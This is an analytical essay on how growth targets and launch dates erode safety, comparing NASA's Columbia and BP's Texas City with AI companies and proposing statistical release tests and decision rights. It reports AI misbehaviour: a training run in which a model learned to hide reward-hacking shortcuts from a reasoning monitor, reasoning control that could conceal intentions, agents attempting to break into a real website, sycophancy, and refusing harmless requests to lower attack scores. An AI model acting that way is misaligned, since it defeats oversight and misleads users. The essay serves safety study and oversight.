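Few experiments have measured that neglect. In one that Staw and Boettger published in 1990, students proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure promoting their business college. It contained errors of both grammar and content. Some students had the goal of correcting the grammar, some had the goal of correcting the content, and the rest were told only to do their best. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error. The content errors were obvious, so students who missed them probably weren't looking for them.

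Adding a second goal for the neglected property may not solve the problem. In a 1992 study, Gilliland and Landis gave people selecting stocks a quantity goal and a quality goal. When both goals were difficult, participants sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal. An AI team with demanding growth and safety targets could face the same choice.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had reviewed four decades of research on goals, wrote a hostile reply to *Goals Gone Wild*. According to CBS News, they accused the critics of relying too much on anecdotes and of generally poor scholarship. They had warned of pitfalls themselves and proposed ways to avoid them, so they thought the remedy was better goals rather than fewer. They also asked whether an experiment linking difficult goals to cheating was typical.

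*On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues that most of Locke and Latham's remedies were untested, and that the usual experiment gives participants no chance to cheat or to neglect something the researcher isn't measuring. That limitation explains why contrary findings are rare, but it isn't a substitute for them. The experiments show that a narrow goal can divert attention within a single task. They don't show how large the effect is in a company, where people have months to notice a problem and colleagues who may point it out.

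### A launch date becomes the goal

In 2001 NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing political support for expanding the station if the launch slipped. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the date was realistic when managers approved it. Delays then used up the slack, but NASA kept the date. Meeting it would have taken ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months.

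The two programme managers briefed the head of NASA every month, and typically more than half of their slides covered the days to spare before Node 2. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but staff described a great deal of it, and the Board concluded that the evidence supported the staff's account. At an AI company, the equivalent evidence would be regular reports to the chief executive, which reveal more about priorities than a mission statement does. The OpenAI memo that set a 5% growth target for daily users is evidence of this kind, though it is only one document.

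NASA directed its people and equipment toward the goal. Managers planned work over the winter holidays, approved a third shift and reduced some testing at the Kennedy Space Center. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last mission, and most of them were due to work on the next one too, which left little time to recertify.

But the date can't explain all of the shuttle programme's problems. The programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and NASA had already outsourced some safety oversight. To confirm that a goal shifted resources, an investigator needs to compare allocations before and after the goal was announced, preferably alongside figures for a similar team that the goal did not affect.

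In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Leike's complaint fits the idea that resources went to more prominent goals, but a shortage in the first year did not by itself break a four-year promise. A monthly record of the computing time each team requested and received would settle most of the dispute over the team's resources.

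A commercial goal may also influence which safety research gets done. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or about containing a system that does not act as its developer intends.

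The second largest group, with 19 papers, was about what happens inside a model, a topic with less obvious commercial use. A count of papers also leaves out unpublished work and doesn't measure staff or computing time. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that commercial usefulness decides what safety researchers study, and the count is more than two years old.

### The wrong safety number at Texas City

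BP's managers did measure safety at Texas City, and their main measure, the number of recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, was improving. This rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls. Process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, depends on other things, such as sound pipes, working alarms and trained operators. BP's version of the rate also counted a death the same as an injury, so either would raise it by 0.05 at a site with 2,000 workers.

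On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed the liquid falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate alarm failed to go off. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited, probably because of an idling truck. The 15 people who died were contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit.

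The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) shows how far the two kinds of safety had diverged:

| Measure at Texas City | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded injury rate | | "Best ever", according to managers in July 2004 |
| Leaks and other losses of containment per year | 399 (2002) | 607 (2004) |
| Process safety action items closed (target 90%) | 95% (2002) | 79% (2004) |
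| Central training staff | 28 | 8 |

BP tracked the leaks but did not use them to manage the refinery. The injury rate did affect bonuses and decisions. BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held off because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

The fall in completed action items is unusually direct evidence about incentives. Action items were repairs and other changes that staff had agreed to make for process safety. In 2003 BP removed their completion rate from its bonus formula, and the refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since then. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this when the reward for one task disappears and rewards for others remain. But budgets and managers were also changing, and there is no comparison with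 a refinery that kept the old formula, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the new formula.

At an AI company, a low rate of harmful answers to blunt requests could be misleading in the same way. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's safety tests. To find out whether a goal has shaped testing, an investigator could list every test with the date it was introduced, who sees the result and what happens if the model fails. If most tests added after the goal was announced track progress toward it, and few of the safety tests can stop a release, that confirms the goal has shaped testing.

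### Doubts without numbers

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. After 82 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Staff made three separate requests, but managers declined to obtain the pictures.

Without pictures, the engineers had to rely on Crater, a formula that estimates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's protective tiles. It had a reputation for overestimating damage, but its makers had checked it only against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that this piece was 640 times larger; the Board later put it at 400 times. A slide summarising the analysis had a title about the "conservatism" of the test data and mentioned the difference in size only at the bottom. A senior manager could easily have read it without realising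 that lives were at risk.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, and managers had refused them the pictures that might have shown it. The Board suggests that a manager should have asked, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." When evidence is poor, neither side can prove much, so the decision largely depends on who has the burden of proof.

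The launch date's influence on these decisions is less certain. Columbia was not flying to the space station, although NASA planned to modify it for station flights immediately after this mission. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked about the foam mostly because it might affect the next launch. The Board says only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions.

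OpenAI similarly chose HH, which users preferred, although some expert testers thought it felt off. But the number that outweighed their doubts accurately measured the headline goal, whereas at NASA a formula gave false reassurance about safety. Confirming this step elsewhere would require minutes of release meetings that record who objected, whether the objection reached the person deciding, and what evidence would have been enough to delay. If vague doubts never stop a release while small measured gains often justify one, decision-makers are giving numbers more weight than judgement. A few cases chosen because they ended badly can't establish this, since doubts must also have been overruled in many releases that went well.

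### Exceptions that seem to have worked

The shuttle's designers had required that the fuel tank shed no debris. Yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight, and NASA gradually came to treat it as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept events that are not supposed to happen because earlier ones did no serious harm. In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank as the piece that later fatally damaged Columbia. Managers had classified every earlier known foam loss from that spot as an in-flight anomaly, but they did not classify this one that way. They asked for a fix but set the deadline after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's.

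A short run of harmless outcomes is weak evidence of safety. If each event has a probability *p* of causing disaster, independently of the others, the probability that *n* events in a row cause none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The Board knew of seven losses of foam from that part of the tank, including Columbia's. Even if each loss had a one-in-three chance of destroying the shuttle, there was still about a 9% chance of the shuttle surviving all six earlier ones. Similarly, an AI developer whose releases each carried a 10% risk of a serious accident would still have a 12% chance of getting through 20 of them without one. Harm from a chatbot can also take months to come to light, so a release that seems safe may have caused harm that nobody has noticed yet.

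According to the Board, each decision to launch with known faults seemed correct to NASA's managers when they considered it alone, so it would be wrong to conclude that they knew they were gambling. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, compared such launches to Russian roulette, but the Board says the resemblance is clear only in hindsight. An investigator would have to look at the decisions together to detect normalisation. A log of exceptions would confirm it if reviewers justified each new exception by citing the previous one, without new tests or analysis. Public evidence from AI companies doesn't include such a log, so normalisation is the least well supported part of the route in their case.

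### What staff at AI companies report

Recent accounts from AI companies describe the pressures in more detail than the decisions. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models have been difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders expect a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

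Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several also felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The delay is better evidence than a promise, because Anthropic gave up time it could have used to compete. But security also protects trade secrets, so the delay doesn't prove that the company would make the same sacrifice for a safety property with no commercial value. The employees' accounts have limits too. They are anonymous, they concern what executives might do, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter.

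Some of Mills's sources would keep the most advanced models inside the companies. This would reduce the pressure to release them but also bypass any test that applies only at release. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Growth may weaken the professional norms that protect unmeasured work. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 employees. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to maintain its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The company says it remains true to its vision of putting safety at the centre. Five people can't establish how a workforce of thousands has changed, and rapid hiring could have changed the culture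 whatever the company's goal.

Resignations are similarly ambiguous. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly left within a week of each other in February. Their departures could be a response to neglect of safety, but they could also cause it, since the people most likely to object are no longer at the release meeting. As with xAI's safety staffing, it would help to know how many people left, whether the companies replaced them and how much authority their successors had.

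### Inattention, competition or accepted risk

Even with complete records, the same sequence of events could have different causes. Leaders may not notice a danger. They may see it but believe that a delay would let a rival take the market. Or they may understand the risk and decide that the gain is worth it. These explanations predict different behaviour and require different remedies.

| Explanation | Prediction | Remedy |
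|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Leaders change course when a clear warning reaches them | Tests for the missing property, and a direct route for bad news |
| Competition | Leaders take more risk when rivals are close, and support limits that bind everyone | Rules or agreements that cover all developers |
| Accepted risk | Leaders continue after clear warnings, even when a delay would cost little | People outside the project who can stop it, and penalties for those who go ahead |

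Inattention explains much of what happened at NASA. Managers had convinced themselves that foam was not dangerous, and engineers' worried emails never reached the management team. This was more than bad luck, because Ham called the earlier justification for flying despite the foam "lousy" and managers turned down the chance to learn more. A goal can make leaders inattentive by shaping which questions they ask, so a new reporting channel will do little if nobody wants to hear the reports.

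Inattention explains less of what happened at Texas City. Managers had received warnings about ageing equipment and budget cuts since 2002. A plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". In July 2004 the refinery's leaders had told a senior BP executive that they preferred to rely on staff and procedures instead of new equipment. They acknowledged that this would save capital but could increase the risk of breaking safety and environmental rules. They seem to have accepted that risk, although they may not have understood that an explosion could result.

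BP's group executives asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager argued against it but won back less than half. Consultants who surveyed the workforce found that even well-informed managers might economise on maintenance because the savings counted immediately, while the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". Leaders at an AI company could face the same temptation if a model's harms appear after they have changed jobs. Tying some of their pay to a model's safety record over several years would address this directly, though nobody appears to have tested this at an AI company.

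Competition among AI developers is plainly strong. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT cited it when he declared the code orange over growth. Mills reports that Sam Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's alignment lead publicly agreed that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. If competition explains developers' choices, we would expect their leaders to support common limits. But a leader who had simply accepted the risk might also call for limits, because doing so requires little of a leader until someone is ready to impose them.

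The industrial cases also show that an organisation can neglect safety even without a close rival. NASA's schedule pressure came from the White House and Congress, years after the Soviet Union had stopped competing with it in space. Texas City made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, the most of any BP refinery, while executives were asking it to cut spending. An agreement among AI developers might therefore remove the pressure of competition but leave internal targets in place.

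All three explanations probably apply to AI companies to some degree, and employees' complaints to Mills already suggest different ones. Executives who choose profits over safety have knowingly accepted a risk, unlike those who are out of touch with it. A clear written warning would help distinguish the explanations. Once a named leader has received one, inattention can no longer explain a decision to go ahead. If the leader then refuses even a short delay that would give rivals no real advantage, competition can't explain much of that decision either.

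## Testing each release for lost safety

A failed test can be the clear written warning that rules out inattention, provided the people involved agreed on its terms before they saw the result. Companies that run online experiments already have a method for this. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. The change must improve at least one success metric, which the team is trying to raise, and pass a test on every guardrail metric. In one example, a team wants to increase the minutes of music people play, and a guardrail on podcast minutes checks that the extra listening doesn't simply replace podcasts.

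An AI developer can use an attack success rate as a guardrail in the same way. Spotify compares random groups of its own users, whereas safety testers compare two models on prompts someone chose. A pass is therefore evidence only about attacks like those in the test.

### What to settle before the test

The developer first needs a baseline, a named earlier model that it can still run. For most releases, this is the version already in use. For a model fine-tuned on a new language, it is the model before fine-tuning, because that training can weaken refusals. Li and colleagues found that violations rose in four of nine successor models, and they recommend running benchmarks like theirs as regression tests.

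The comparison also needs two sets of prompts, one persistent and one fresh. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual framework for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on both. The persistent set makes versions comparable, but developers gradually learn its contents, and it leaves out dangers that emerged after it was written. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark that adds risks as governments write rules about them, gained 21 categories in one update, including theft of a model's weights and autonomous cyberattacks.

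Models also did worse on average on that benchmark's modernised prompts. A low score on fresh prompts is therefore evidence of a regression only if the old version did better on the same prompts, so testers have to run both versions. If the new version beats the old one on the persistent set but not on the fresh set, the developer has probably trained it to pass the test.

Someone then has to decide how large a loss is tolerable. They can't get this number from statistics, because it depends on how bad the harm is and what the release offers in return. If they set it after seeing the results, they may be tempted to choose whatever number lets the release through.

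Finally, the test needs a named person to maintain the prompts, record the tolerated loss in advance and respond when the model fails. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for improving an industrial recommender. When a change fails a guardrail, the system sends it to a human reviewer instead of rejecting it outright. This could work for safety, but only if the release waits for the reviewer, since otherwise a model could be released despite failing the test.

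The guardrails in *AgentX* are less suitable for safety because they combine several indicators, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. If safety were tested this way, a less safe release could pass by improving enough on the headline goal. Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each severe harm, and no amount of usefulness can make up for exceeding one.

### Making the new version prove itself

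An ordinary significance test checks whether the data show that the new version is worse. A small test will rarely show this, so a developer can pass by testing very little. A non-inferiority test instead starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least the tolerated loss, or margin. The version passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. The Columbia investigators thought NASA should have applied this burden of proof.

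Suppose that the old version gives harmful answers to 5% of adversarial prompts and the margin is 2 percentage points. The developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that is really 2 points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is unchanged. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the standard formula for the number of observations. In its one-sided form, the number of prompts for each version is

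*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *m*²,

where *p* is the attack success rate and *m* the margin. The constants *z*₁ = 1.645 and *z*₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The result is

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (2.487)² / 0.02² ≈ 1,470.

With that many prompts, the old version would give about 74 harmful answers, and the new one would pass with at most 83. The test allows far fewer extra harmful answers than the 29 in a 2-point rise, because some of the apparent safety could be luck.

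Smaller tests are much less useful. With 330 prompts, an unchanged version would pass only 32% of the time. An ordinary significance test with the same number of prompts would miss a real 2-point rise about 71% of the time, and the release would go ahead. Halving the margin to 1 point, however, raises the requirement to about 5,870 prompts.

Without a margin, a test can reject a revision over a single answer. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises the safety instructions around an existing model and rejects any revision that raises the rate of unsafe behaviour. On a set of about 90 prompts, the system rejected two revisions that would have raised the rate from 1.1% to 2.2% and 3.3%, a difference of one or two answers. These may have been good decisions. The system also rejected a revision because an error had deleted one prompt, and 1 unsafe answer out of 89 is a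 slightly higher rate than 1 out of 90.

A margin can let small losses accumulate over successive releases. With 1,470 prompts, a version that is half a percentage point worse will pass more often than not. Ten such releases in a row would double the attack success rate from 5% to 10%, even though each looked acceptable compared with the one before. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each release with an older, fixed baseline and by setting a ceiling on the attack success rate, which will also catch omissions.

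Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a team submits ten candidates that are each 2 points worse and tests each on new prompts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The owner should therefore record every attempt and require stronger evidence from later ones.

### Why the same prompts help

The figure of 1,470 applies when the two versions' results are independent. Results usually aren't independent when both versions answer the same prompts, because a prompt that one version fails is more likely to make the other fail. Prompts on which the versions agree add no noise to the comparison, so it depends only on the prompts where they disagree.

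In the formula, the share of prompts on which the versions disagree replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*). That share is 9.5% if the results are independent and the attack success rate is 5%. If the versions disagree on only 4% of prompts, the developer needs about 620 prompts. The reduction in prompts depends on how similar the versions are, so it is safest to estimate the disagreement from a pilot test.

Matching also shows testers which cases to examine. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for programming agents, compared Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.8-27B on 812 combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. On 310 combinations, attacks compromised the older model at least once in four runs but never compromised the newer one. The reverse happened on five. The newer model clearly did better overall, but engineers should read those five combinations first because they may reveal a new weakness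 that is not visible in the total.

Near-copies of a prompt have the opposite effect. Suppose a set of 1,470 prompts consists of 147 requests, each phrased ten ways, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.3. The set then provides only about as much information as 400 independent prompts. Chae and colleagues' jailbreak test of national models had this weakness.

### One language in nine

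Suppose that a developer tests nine languages, each with an attack success rate of 5%. In the new version, one language rises to 20% and the others stay the same. The average is now

(8 × 5% + 20%) / 9 = 6.7%.

That is a rise of 1.7 points, inside the 2-point margin. A larger test will only establish more firmly that the average is within the limit, but speakers of the ninth language get four times as many harmful answers. Abbas and colleagues therefore argue that limits on severe harm must hold for each affected group separately.

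Separate tests don't require a stricter significance level, because every language has to pass. A version that is really 2 points worse in Hindi has at most a 5% chance of approval, however many other tests there are. Schultzberg also argues that releasing a change that truly improves a success metric is correct even if a guardrail wrongly passed. This doesn't carry over to AI safety, where guardrails are meant to prevent such releases.

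Good releases will often fail by chance. If each of nine independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged version, all nine will pass only 0.8⁹, or 13%, of the time. A team whose good releases usually fail will soon stop taking the tests seriously. Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by dividing the tolerated risk of a false alarm among the guardrails. With nine languages, each test may wrongly fail an unchanged version 2.2% of the time instead of 20%. If the two versions' results are independent, this takes about 3,170 prompts per language, or 29,000 in total, for each version.

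Each type of harm needs the same treatment, since a model can become safer on fraud and less safe on self-harm. Nine languages and ten types of harm make 90 combinations, and testing them all to this standard would take about 431,000 prompts. A smaller design tests each language across all harms and each harm across all languages. It needs about 37,000 prompts, because each prompt counts toward both a language and a harm. But it can miss a loss confined to one combination. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 20% only on Hindi prompts about fraud, the Hindi average rises by 1.5 points and the fraud average by 1.7, and both are again inside the margin. A sensible compromise is to use the smaller design for most harms and test the most serious ones separately in every language.

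### Which version did anyone test?

A test result protects users only if they get the version that was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests.

| What outsiders can find | Companies, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Names for individual model versions | 9 |
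| Safety results with figures | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| The exact version that took the safety tests | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the company is serving that version | 0 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |

Only Anthropic names the version it tested, and some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not link either name to the dated version that customers can select. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases.

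One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score. The study also covers only public information, so the companies may keep precise records internally, but it establishes that a customer or regulator can't check whether a model has changed. The companies seem to have chosen this, because one hosting company, Replicate, identifies each model by a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Anyone who notes the fingerprint during a test can later confirm that the model is identical.

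Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, adjust a filter or send some requests to a cheaper model. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules under which a large shift in capability or refusals would trigger a full re-evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour an update to the documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt a public notice. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and the rules would be harder to apply to downloadable models, which anyone can modify.

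Rules like these would remove some discretion over which releases to test. In April 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI may still have tested the model internally. But a model can be less safe than the one it replaces even if it isn't the company's best.

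### Properties nobody thought to measure

None of this helps with a property that has no test. Cheng notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. Developers should therefore run each new test on models already in use as well as on the next one.

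Letting experts use the model freely gives the best chance of noticing such a property before release, as when OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about HH. People outside the company can bring different assumptions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological dangers, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Testers assigned to one danger will mostly learn more about that danger, so some should have no assignment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), reported that outside testers gave Gemini agents an impossible task and saw them try to break into a real organisation's website.

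Even good testers will miss rare failures. If a model fails badly in one conversation in 10,000, then 1,470 conversations have only a 14% chance of including such a failure, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. A staged release, which starts with a small share of users, can supply that many quickly. It exposes fewer people to failures than a full release, but it still exposes some, so it should follow the other tests, not replace them. It also works poorly for downloadable models and for harm that takes months to develop.

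A staged release is useful only if someone looks at what happens. User reports are one source of evidence, and complaints about HH reached OpenAI within days. But people tend to report what annoys them, and someone whose delusion the model has encouraged may be delighted with it. The developer therefore also has to examine a sample of conversations, with suitable privacy protections, for patterns that users wouldn't report.

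The hardest task is deciding how a tester's vague doubt should affect the release date. Nothing will ship if every doubt can stop a release, but expert testing is pointless when its doubts never can. One workable rule would let any tester delay a release briefly, provided they try to make the doubt specific. The tester would write down what seems wrong and collect examples. Colleagues would then read pairs of answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which version wrote each, and judge which answer showed more of the fault.

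For HH, colleagues might have been asked which answer flattered the user more. If the two versions flattered equally, colleagues would pick the new one in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. Such a result would justify holding the release while someone wrote a proper test, which would then join the persistent set. A weaker result would not prove the doubt wrong, since 20 pairs can miss a moderate difference. The owner could ask for more pairs or let the release proceed and monitor it for that fault. Either way, there would be a record of the doubt and of who decided.

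### When the safety score becomes the goal

All these tests produce numbers, and a team that has to reach a safety number may pursue it as narrowly as any other headline goal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses an example from Google's own training, a run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

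The model learned to mention its shortcuts less often. Cheng quotes passages from Google's safety report showing that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

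A developer that judged the model by its reasoning would have reported a large improvement in safety while the behaviour got worse. The evidence for the cause is fairly good, because in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model continued to mention hacking about as often as before. However, this run was small and not part of any production model, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how large it would be elsewhere.

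Google takes the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A release test puts less direct pressure on a model, because nobody uses the result as a reward in training. The pressure returns if engineers train the model on the prompts it failed and then retest it. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their proposal has this weakness, and that a company could satisfy the reference tests while the model's behaviour drifted in areas they don't cover. They suggest rotating the tests and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

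Two features of guardrails also limit the incentive to game them. First, once a model has passed, a higher score brings no further benefit, unlike a higher place on a leaderboard. The temptation is therefore strongest for a team just short of the threshold. Second, one guardrail can expose gaming of another. The easiest way to lower an attack success rate is to refuse more of everything, so a developer should also set a limit on refusals of harmless requests. *Enmo Safety* tracked both rates, and one of its revisions cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% on its development set without any rise in unsafe behaviour.

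Another criticism is that some safety benchmarks mainly measure capability. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements, so it will do better on a test of truthfulness even if it is no more honest. Such a test is a poor guardrail because its score will rise with capability and stay high while other aspects of safety decline. Low capability can also make a model look safe, as it did for several national models in XL-SafetyBench that could not give a coherent answer. *V³AST-Bench* guards against this by comparing two models only on tasks both can do.

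To find out whether a test has this fault, a developer can check how well general exam scores predict the safety score across many models. If they predict it almost perfectly, the safety test adds little information. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.48 for safety and its non-reasoning relative V3.2 scored 0.52, which is slight evidence that the benchmark's scores don't simply follow reasoning ability. But the two models differ in more than reasoning, and one pair can't settle the question for the whole benchmark.

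## Who can stop a release, and what protects safety work

Even a well-designed safety test protects nobody if the people who want to launch can ignore the result. A company therefore has to decide in advance who may set a threshold, who may stop a release and who may overrule the stop.

### Decision rights

One workable division of these rights looks like this:

| Decision | Who should make it | What to write down |
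|---|---|---|
| Set or change a threshold | Someone whose success doesn't depend on the launch | Old and new values, reason, date |
| Stop a release after a failed test | The owner of the test, without asking permission | Result, exact version tested |
| Grant an exception | One named executive outside the product team | Reason, expected harm, expiry date |

The expiry date keeps one exception from being used to justify the next, as happened with NASA's foam. The first row matters as much as the second, because anyone who can remove a threshold doesn't need an exception to it. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* notes that OpenAI published a new edition of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The new edition dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks to check before release. This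 probably made no difference to the GPT-4o update, which wasn't designed to manipulate anyone, but it shows how easily a company can change its own rules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually specific about who decides whether to go ahead. Staff write a report assessing the risks of the company's models. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by other companies' models. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously,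 including to someone who doesn't answer to the officer. But in most cases the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue, shares the final decision.

OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for one kind of danger, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch OpenAI's models during training and testing. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

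### What became of OpenAI's promises

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to change how it approved releases. At least at first, it kept its promise to test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-5's main chat model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. The card doesn't give a score above which OpenAI would have stopped the launch.

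A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for ChatGPT's August update, has no section on sycophancy. It does cover emotional reliance, where the chatbot encourages users to depend on it in an unhealthy way. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately, but readers can't tell whether sycophancy rose or fell.

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This is hard to check because a blocked launch may leave no public trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the clearest progress. It describes new blocking tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends, which Astra had to go through before OpenAI's staff could use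 it widely as a coding agent. These tests may well cover deception, but testing alignment is different from testing a chatbot's personality.

In a less encouraging case, OpenAI released its August update to ChatGPT despite a safety regression it called statistically significant. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI said it had released the model because online experiments showed no increase in bad responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

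This is a better reason than the one for releasing the flattering GPT-4o, because the online experiments counted bad answers as well as satisfied users. But its strength depends on the size of the experiments, which OpenAI doesn't give. In ordinary use, about 5 in 100,000 answers from earlier GPT-5 models broke the self-harm rules. At that rate, an experiment would need about 124,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a tripling, and about 1.2 million for the same chance of detecting a 50% increase. OpenAI has enough traffic for either, and could settle the question by publishing the size of the experiments.

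OpenAI also promised in May to give more weight to hands-on testing, so that human doubts could stop a launch despite good numbers. No published case shows this happening. In one case OpenAI clearly did give human judgment more weight, but in favour of release. GPT-5's main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, and OpenAI released it after its researchers read the offending answers and judged them low in severity. OpenAI later merged the Model Behavior team, whose members had been uneasy about the flattering version, into the larger group that trains the models, according to Nerdschalk, a small technology site. The team of about 14 may now have more influence over training but less independence when it objects.

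OpenAI promised that "in some cases" an "alpha" phase would let ordinary users opt in to try a model and comment on it. There is no clear sign that this has happened, though the qualifier means OpenAI has not strictly broken its promise. Two later programmes sound similar but had other purposes. Astra's alpha testers got early access for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a limited release, requested by the US government, to trusted partners.

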